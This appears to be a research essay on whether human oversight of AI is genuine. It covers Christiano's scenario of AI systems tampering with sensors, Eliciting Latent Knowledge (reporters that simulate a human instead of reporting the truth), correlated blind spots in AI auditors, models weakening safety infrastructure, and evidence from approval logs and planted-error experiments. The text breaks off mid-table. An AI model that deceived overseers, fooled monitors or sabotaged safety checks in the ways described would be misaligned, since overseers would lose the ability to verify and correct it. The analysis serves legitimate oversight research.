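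The loss at the fourth stage is more serious because the owner then understands neither the factory nor the camera. If he still understood the camera, he could learn something from it about the factory.

The loss of control is even harder to notice. For a long time in the scenario, people could shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would make itself militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems produce convincing forecasts of that outcome.

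Christiano assumes that the systems keep doing what their training rewarded, which was producing results that people would approve of even after an investigation, so most of this requires no secret plan. He also considers systems that behave well in training to gain power later, and expects them to fail in similar ways, usually somewhat earlier.

### AI auditors checking AI

Using AI to check AI is also one of the main hopes for keeping oversight real. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this amplified oversight. If one model's work contains a subtle flaw that a human judge would miss, a second model points it out and explains it. The judge then only has to recognise the flaw to be able to penalise the first model.

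But someone has to check the second model too, and a third model would raise the same problem. The regress ends only where a person can verify a claim directly. Christiano's scenario describes what happens if people never can. When they investigate a suspicious factory, some of their AI auditors tell them that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always say that there is a problem but that they can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. An auditor that always gives the same verdict provides no evidence about whether there is a problem, and combining the two kinds doesn't help.

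Auditors can also fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar language models' errors are, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. If it continues, AI auditors will share the most blind spots with the systems they audit just when people rely on them most.

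Suppose, using invented numbers, that each auditor misses 20% of dangerous factories and never raises a false alarm. If three auditors err independently, the probability that they all miss the same dangerous factory is 0.2³ = 0.008, so three clean verdicts are 125 times as likely for a safe factory as for a dangerous one. Now suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot that every auditor shares. All three then miss a dangerous factory about 15% of the time. Three clean verdicts are now less than 7 times as likely for a safe factory, and adding a thousand more auditors would barely raise that ratio.

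### Losing influence without deception

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over companies and governments even if every AI system did what its users asked. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to run. A government needs taxpayers, and an army needs soldiers, who may refuse an order. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, much of this pressure on institutions would disappear without any change in the law.

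Rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar revenue, are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Competition drives the process, because a company that has people review every important decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may eventually go out of business. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing ones mean. Oversight boards would still meet, but any review of an automated agency might depend on more AI. Fixing one problem can also create another. Supporting citizens who have lost their jobs, for example, makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

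The reports in this scenario could all be true, whereas in Christiano's they eventually become false. An independent camera would therefore be little help, because people lack the power to act on what it shows.

This also makes the process easier to measure, at least in principle. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These figures could move for years while the economy looked healthy. But they would be hard to interpret, because a board that adopts nearly all of an AI system's proposals may just have delegated well. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no external standard for judging how far an institution serves people. They also don't estimate how likely the outcome is, and their argument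 is weaker if AI replaces people in many jobs but leaves them indispensable in others.

A similar drift could begin inside a single AI developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens the company's safety infrastructure and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might cause it by relying too much on AI. Severe harm also doesn't always require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide it.

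AI agents may also make their overseers less capable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply an old observation about automation to AI agents: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. They also suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and if that feedback includes approvals from people who have stopped paying attention, training may favour work that is easy to approve over work that is good. This is a position paper and the loop is a hypothesis, but it shows how ordinary fatigue could produce systems like those in Christiano's scenario without anyone intending it.

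### The diamond in the vault

Asking the AI seems to be the one remaining remedy. A system that controls a factory presumably has some internal representation of what the factory makes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about the difficulty of getting the system to report this. "Latent" knowledge here means facts that a model's internal computation tracks but its output may not reveal.

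"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. The system includes a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show afterwards. People look at the predicted video and say whether they like it. The system then searches for actions that lead to videos people like.

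This works for most action sequences, and the diamond stays where it is. But some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft and the picture, because they are why the camera would still show a diamond.

The developers therefore attach a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations in which people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in situations too complicated for people to follow.

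Training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

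Let k(x) be the answer that the predictor's internal state supports in situation x, and h(x) the answer that a person would give. The translator always outputs k(x) and the simulator always outputs h(x). People supply the correct answers for training, so a reporter r loses a point whenever r(x) ≠ h(x). The developers use only situations in which people are certainly right, where

h(x) = k(x)

Both reporters therefore get a perfect score. Any answer that people can check is equally probable from either reporter, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and asking more checkable questions would not change it. The reporters differ only where h(x) ≠ k(x), and in those cases people would mark the wrong answer as correct.

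Human error makes the problem worse because it leads training to favor the simulator. If people mislabel one training example in 1,000, the simulator reproduces the mistake and keeps its perfect score, while the translator is penalized for its correct answer.

Christiano and colleagues favour installing more cameras to make theft harder, but they object to relying on them. The system could look for plans that fool the larger set of cameras, and people would need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. Sending a person to look inside the vault has the same weakness, because in the worst case the system could incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself.

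### What could break the tie

One approach is to find training examples on which the two reporters disagree. A person could operate the vault, trick the people watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will notice nothing, so a reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer and be penalized in training.

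However, a reporter could simulate a more patient observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses, and so match the operator's answer without translating what the predictor knows. Developers could go further and use AI to teach people new science, so that they could devise and label more sophisticated tricks, but the reporter could then simulate these better-informed people. It would still fail on tricks that rely on something the predictor has learned and people have not, and no amount of human labelling can cover those cases.

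The other approach is to look for a difference in how the two reporters work, since they behave identically in training. The translator needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything they see. The dictionary might well be shorter, so developers could favour the translator by penalising complexity. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters and the dictionary needs one for every 1,000 in the predictor. If the predictor has a billion parameters, the dictionary needs only 1 million, but if it has a trillion, the dictionary needs 1 billion and the penalty favours the simulator. The penalty would therefore fail when the predictor had become much more powerful than the people overseeing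 it.

Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computing time was more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that well-chosen training examples would make honesty the policy that needs less computing time. They also considered comparing answers across situations. If a reporter reports tampering when a corner of the picture is visible but reports none in an almost identical case where that corner is hidden, it is probably simulating a person.

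In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

In one winning idea, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. The camera catches the movement on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Very little has changed in the vault, so the translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise such jumps. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world in something like sentences, where adding the word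 "not" reverses the meaning, and that a faithful translator's answers would then jump too.

ARC rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe a plausible case in which it would fail, however unlikely. A method that fails this test might still work on every system anyone builds. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50%.

### What research had achieved by 2026

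*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a formal version of part of this reasoning. It distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which state what the system's own model of the world makes most probable. For example, a weather-reporting system with a jammed wind gauge might give an honest but incorrect report of the wind.

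One example is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, which are always right in training. The system may learn to judge whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would conclude. Both policies are optimal on the training examples, but they give different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to see.

The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator (an "evaluation simulator"). A companion result is that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system will be an evaluation simulator.

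Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but their theorem gives no estimate of how often it would fail. They assume that the system and its developers share the same set of concepts, which is generous, and that the system performs optimally under every change of conditions, which no real system does. They offer no solution, but the theorem's condition about having no preference suggests where to look for one, because a method that examines internal computation could rate one of two systems that behave identically above the other.

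Researchers have tried to recover what a model knows using models whose knowledge they can check. *MechELK* (2026) proposes a method that searches a model's internal activity for the answer it has learned, and tests it on three open models. The test questions include 817 on which people often hold false beliefs and 1,200 factual ones put to "quirky" models, which were trained to answer wrongly while retaining the right answer. Such a test can show that a method recovers knowledge that a model withholds, but only where the experimenters already have the answers. Success would raise confidence in the method but would not settle whether it works on concepts that people lack.

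Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, yet denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They then gave an AI auditor various tools for guessing the secret, many of which beat simple baselines. The most effective tools had the model continue a text that someone had already begun, and needed no access to its internals. This is good evidence that models can fail to keep a secret. But the secrets were simple enough for a person to understand at once, whereas the hard cases in the vault example involve things that people could not have thought of.

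*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different method, in which developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range from poor to better. When they use the model, they ask for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. They hope the model has learned what improves as oversight improves and can continue the trend. But the developers can't check behaviour that far along the trend, so the model could instead learn what a somewhat more careful person would believe.

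Even a complete solution to ELK might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, a follow-up post, describes plausible cases in which the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains all the information needed to find it, yet even a direct translator would say the diamond was in the vault whether or not it was. By late 2026, researchers had stated the problem more precisely and had some methods that work where people can check the answer, but none of this work guarantees an honest report where they can't.

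### Objections and replies

Christiano wrote that his scenario makes alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, somewhat harder than he expected and ends worse, at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile in such respects. It also unfolds over about three years, though he thought anything from three to 30 plausible and expected people to have more time and make more progress. But he also made society more competent than he expected it to be. The early stages depend least on the pessimistic assumptions. People can start judging results and buying AI-written audits whether or not alignment is hard, but the final seizure of the sensors also requires the remaining safeguards to fail.

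A reader asked Christiano why a security AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the others. He answered that if it could explain the danger comprehensibly, people would train systems to do that, and the plot would fail. The scenario therefore needs dangerous plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. Christiano said this was one of the main ways the story is gloomier than what he expects. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can recognise most serious dangers once they see a good explanation. If they can, AI auditors can keep oversight real, but otherwise each auditor needs another to check it, without end.

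No observation could reveal a perfect facade of oversight, just as no observation could reveal that life is a dream. People don't usually change how they live because life might be a dream, so it is fair to ask why the possibility of a perfect facade deserves more attention.

The main reply is that the vault example has a plausible cause. Developers do train AI systems on human approval, which rewards good appearances wherever they are easier to produce than good outcomes, whereas nobody has a reason to think that anything is producing a dream of ordinary life. The doubt is also much narrower, since it concerns a diamond or a factory and assumes that the truth is represented inside a machine that people can inspect. Finally, the facade takes time to build. In Christiano's scenario, people have years in which they could still check the camera footage against the world, so the argument bears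 on what they should do in that time.

The comparison with scepticism limits what anyone can conclude from good reports. If such reports are equally likely with and without a facade, it is as much a mistake to treat them as a sign of deception as it is to be reassured by them. Any reason for suspicion has to come from elsewhere, such as how developers trained the systems and who built the sensors.

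The most practical objection is that facades are hard to maintain, because a liar has to keep every camera, invoice, witness and power bill consistent with the others. If a facade has a 95% chance of surviving each of 100 independent checks, it has about a 0.6% chance of surviving them all. Christiano and colleagues mention a related result from the theory of computation. Two witnesses generally find it far harder to sustain a false story than one does, provided they can't communicate and neither knows what the other has been asked. Questioning two witnesses separately can therefore make honesty the easiest policy in cases where questioning only one would not.

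A commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the vault example, pointed out that controlling what people observe is easier than controlling the rest of the world. For example, fooling a camera into showing a diamond is easier than protecting a real one from every thief. Christiano and colleagues add that a false story only has to be consistent under the tests that people can apply. Those tests don't become more demanding as the AI improves, so a sufficiently powerful system might pass them easily.

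Above all, the figure of 0.6% assumes that the checks are independent. If one AI system designed, installed and maintains all 100 cameras, they may amount to a single check, which the facade would have a 95% chance of surviving. The objection holds as long as people keep some independent channels and staff who can interpret them. In Christiano's scenario, people lose these without deciding to, because they replace them one at a time with something better, and each replacement produces a better report.

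## Records of oversight in everyday use

Christiano's scenario concerns systems that nobody has built, but people already supervise AI agents every day. Software logs each time they approve, refuse or interrupt something. These logs are an easy source of evidence about oversight because the software keeps them anyway. They show what the overseer did, but seldom whether it was right.

### What users of a coding agent approve

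Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its original default setting, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Most of these actions are routine, but a few could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

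That article reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many people click through by reflex, and it cites the figure in support of a new default, under which an AI classifier, rather than the user, checks actions. The figure fits that explanation, but it would also fit careful users approving the requests of a well-behaved agent.

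Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. Reviewer A reads them all and refuses 27 of the harmful ones, plus three harmless ones by mistake. Reviewer B refuses 30 at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 27 | 0.9 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3 | 29.1 |
| Harmful requests approved | 3 | 29.1 |
| Share of harmful requests caught | 90% | 3% |
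| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

B has about a 40% chance of stopping no harmful requests. Yet the approval rate is the same for both, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the log records coverage, which is complete in both cases, but not the detection rate.

Somebody who knows the work could tell A from B by rechecking each reviewer's 30 refusals. A had good grounds for 27 of them, and B for about one. The approvals need rechecking too, because a reviewer who refused only the three most blatant requests would have had good grounds every time and still let 27 harmful ones through. A random sample of 100 approvals has about a 28% chance of including at least one harmful request if the approvals are A's, and about a 96% chance if they are B's.

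The correct approval rate also depends on how many requests are harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. So the fall in refusals from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two articles is ambiguous. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or the agent may have started making better ones.

Users treat plans differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is more informative because someone who clicks "approve" on everything would reject none, so at least some users read some of what the agent shows them. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which doesn't require recognizing danger. Unsuitable plans may also be much more common than unsuitable commands.

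The 97% approval rate covers only requests that appeared on a screen, and many users have chosen to see fewer of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. If sessions with and without checks averaged the same number of actions that would normally need permission, the bypassed sessions alone would lower the refusal rate from 3% to 2.25% of all such actions.

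Some of these users may be taking a considered risk, for instance by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against treating permission settings as evidence of what users prefer. People may be choosing between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy because the product offers nothing in between. Still, a bypassed check is less misleading than a reflexive approval, because nobody would mistake the resulting log for a record of human review.

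Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those the classifier checked. This shows that serious harm does get past manual approval. The comparison between the two modes is weaker, because users chose their own mode and both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids these problems because the organisers knew which command was dangerous.

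### More automatic approval and more interruptions

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), followed how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

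In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users no longer approve each step but watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have changed from gates to switches. If so, the doubling of automatic approval does not mean less oversight, and a law requiring a person to approve every action would mostly add friction, as Anthropic argues.

Experienced users, who check less, may also interrupt more because more goes wrong. In that case, the interruptions reflect only the problems that users notice, and less obvious faults get through. A regulator who believed this would want to restore some checks before actions are taken, at least for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each step.

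Longer turns could produce the same pattern without any change in attention. Suppose a user has a 0.5% chance of interrupting after each action. The chance of an interruption is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, over a turn of 10 actions, and about 9.5% over a turn of 20. A user who started giving the agent jobs twice as long would therefore seem almost twice as vigilant as before.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching faults. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who had enough help to carry on alone.

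The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the sceptical view that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. Even they let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Those turns are hard to interpret because the log is the same whether the person watched closely and saw no reason to act or was away. Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening doesn't change the particular output, but much of effective oversight consists of it, because the person would have responded if the output had been defective.

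The two trends are averages for accounts of a given age, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. Better data could help show whether experienced users monitor the agent. If they do, their interruptions should cluster just before risky steps and soon after mistakes.

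On Anthropic's public interface, where other companies build their own agents, human oversight decreases as tasks get more complex. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic explains the drop by saying that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but complex tasks still get less oversight.

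Claude Code fills part of the gap itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it does this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. This helps when the agent can tell that it is unsure, but it won't ask when it is confidently wrong, so its questions are not an independent source of oversight.

Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That supports the benign explanation that the agent needed less help. But Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, so the two measurements aren't an outside check.

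### Clerks and doctors who rarely disagreed

In 2014 Polish job centres began using an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 data points. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About 30% of people were placed in the third profile, for which job centres had little to offer in practice. Clerks could override the algorithm's result. According to early statistics cited by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

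By itself, this figure is as ambiguous as Anthropic's 97%, but a government evaluation recorded what the offices thought of the algorithm. In it, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. It is therefore unlikely that clerks left the profiles alone because they agreed with them. According to Niklas, they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. Clerks had formal authority to change a profile, but they could avoid that risk by accepting it.

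The count of overrides also misses some real judgement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, studied the system through interviews, documents and statistics, and found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, clerks asked each person about the main obstacle to returning to work and had to match the answer to one of 22 options, which left them some room for choice. If a clerk picked the option that led to a suitable profile, the log would show that they had accepted the computer's decision.

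Practice differed from office to office. In *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, Niklas describes three habits. Many clerks left the decision to the computer, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A national override rate combines all three habits into one figure. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that earlier research looked mainly at the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on machines, and neglected circumstances such as policy and office organisation. If that is right, a clerk who appears from the log to trust the system too much may just be overworked.

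Review times can be more informative. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims where the treatment was not on a list of those accepted for the diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

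A person reading at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute gets through five words in 1.2 seconds. Because that time is an average, the doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully, but only if they handled the rest even faster. Cigna could reply that a doctor doesn't need to read a patient's file to apply a fixed rule, and for some claims that may be true. In those cases the software made the decision, and the doctor's signature was no evidence that the rule suited the patient.

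### Finished-looking results

A reviewer who looks only at the result can also approve it sincerely and still miss a fault. Passi and Singh saw this during fieldwork at a biology laboratory, where researchers were giving agents test tasks modelled on ordinary laboratory work.

In one task, the agent received data from videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with the light off, and then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the right ones to pass. The researchers had to reconstruct the procedure before they noticed that the agent had duplicated one fly's data to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at almost the group's average speed. If the agent had used a slower fly, the figures would have been wrong and the file would have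 looked just as tidy.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described a subtler fault in another task, labeling whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label can shift by one video frame, even though the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

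Ryo had a quick check for such graphs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the line for one leg should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the lines can still alternate when the labels are off by one frame, so even an expert with a sensible check could approve this result.

Someone who had only glanced at the graph would therefore be about as likely to log "accepted" as someone who had understood the analysis. A record of which intermediate steps the reviewer opened would be more useful. The laboratory was testing the agents and had set time aside to find their mistakes. A scientist who only wanted the fly speeds would have had less reason to look, so we can't infer from the two cases how often such faults go unnoticed in ordinary research.

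### What courts and regulators look for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee routinely apply automated profiles without any real influence on the result.

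The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to two ride-hailing companies in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court considered their review little more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola to explain how it used automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

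In the Uber ruling, the court gave weight to what was missing from the record. That is reasonable where real review would normally leave traces, such as notes of a conversation, because these are more likely to be missing if the review was hollow. It would be less fair to a small firm that reviews cases properly but writes nothing down.

The decisive step can also happen before a case reaches the person who signs off on it. Baum and Laux cite a judgment of the EU's highest court about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The bank clerk who formally grants or refuses the loan may be involved too late to change much.

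Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Baum and Laux explain that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, whereas Article 14 requires a person who is well prepared to intervene. A mandatory signature could satisfy that reading of Article 22 without coming close to meeting Article 14.

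Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the rulings on Article 22 are the better guide to what a court will accept. Article 14 also lists abilities that a company can document with a training certificate and a working stop button, but these don't show whether the overseer ever uses those abilities.

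### Which signs discriminate

A review time too short for the material is strong evidence that the reviewer did not read it all. The log of the trivia question about presidents' birthplaces would take half an hour to read, so someone who approved that run after ten seconds had not read the log, although they might have checked the answer on a map. Ten seconds is enough to review a familiar command that lists the files in a folder. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the material, because the window may have been open on an unattended screen.

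Written reasons help show real oversight if they contain something that the system's recommendation did not. A reviewer can copy "Consistent with risk score" with no effort, but "The driver says his daughter used the second phone, and her school confirms it" requires somebody to have asked, and someone else can verify it. Edits also help, because it is hard to correct a proposal sensibly without reading it. But reviewers can now ask a language model for specific-sounding reasons and edits, so both are stronger evidence when they draw on a source independent of the system.

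Comparing how refusal rates vary with difficulty can distinguish reviewers who refuse the same total number of requests. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example involve deleting data or sending it elsewhere, and that nearly all the harmful requests are among them. Reviewer A might make 27 of the 30 refusals in that group, a refusal rate of 27% there and 0.3% elsewhere. Reviewer B, who picks at random, would refuse about 3% of both groups. A reviewer who refused every third request containing the word "delete" would also show a difference, so the pattern is good evidence of attention to risk but weaker evidence of understanding.

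In practice, oversight doesn't follow risk very closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work. High autonomy was most common in testing (53%) and, as one would hope, less common in security and compliance (39%). But the answers varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Personal habit seems to matter more than what is at stake, although the data were self-reported and these two factors left 70.3% of the variation unexplained.

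Approval rates, signatures, the number of interruptions and the completeness of a log are not enough on their own to distinguish real oversight from the appearance of it. Neither is the number of refusals by an automated system. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto since mid-May included a denial by the new classifier, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but a classifier that blocked actions at random could produce the same rate.

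*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes combining several records before accepting a claim that humans control an agent. The records cover approval times, edits, rejections, whether the reviewer's screen showed the consequences of an action, and the quality of a sample of reviews. If approvals are a formality, the agent should count as more autonomous than company policy describes.

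Reviewers who know someone is measuring them can wait before they click, or refuse a few requests each week, to look careful. A second expert's recheck of sampled decisions is harder to game, because waiting and token refusals don't make the decisions right. But the recheck works only if some of the requests were harmful.

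## Experiments that plant errors in front of human overseers

Rechecking an overseer's decisions reveals little if the system made no mistakes during the period checked. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing known errors to an overseer who doesn't expect them. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how often the overseer catches the errors, which a log of approvals doesn't record.

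These experiments also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A catch rate measured on one kind of error may therefore not carry over to another.

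### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was described to them as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

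Anthropic published these figures in the August 2026 article that announced the classifier as the new default, so it had an interest in the result, and it chose the comparison. The article omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment. A proper comparison needs that rate as well as the rate for harmful commands, because a classifier that blocked nine in ten commands, harmful or not, would have scored about as well. Anthropic's classifier can't be that crude, given how few of Gusto's sessions included a denial.

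Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through. At their usual rate, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's misses. Perhaps they caught fewer because some commands looked harmless to both.

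Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the average how much testers differed. They might all have read about one prompt in seven, or one tester in seven might have read nearly everything while the rest read almost nothing. In the second case, a company could do much better by choosing its reviewers carefully. Distinguishing these possibilities would require several planted commands per person.

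### Checking without finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people do when they review an agent's work, and found that most of them do look at it. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

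In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the planted defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

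| Step reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
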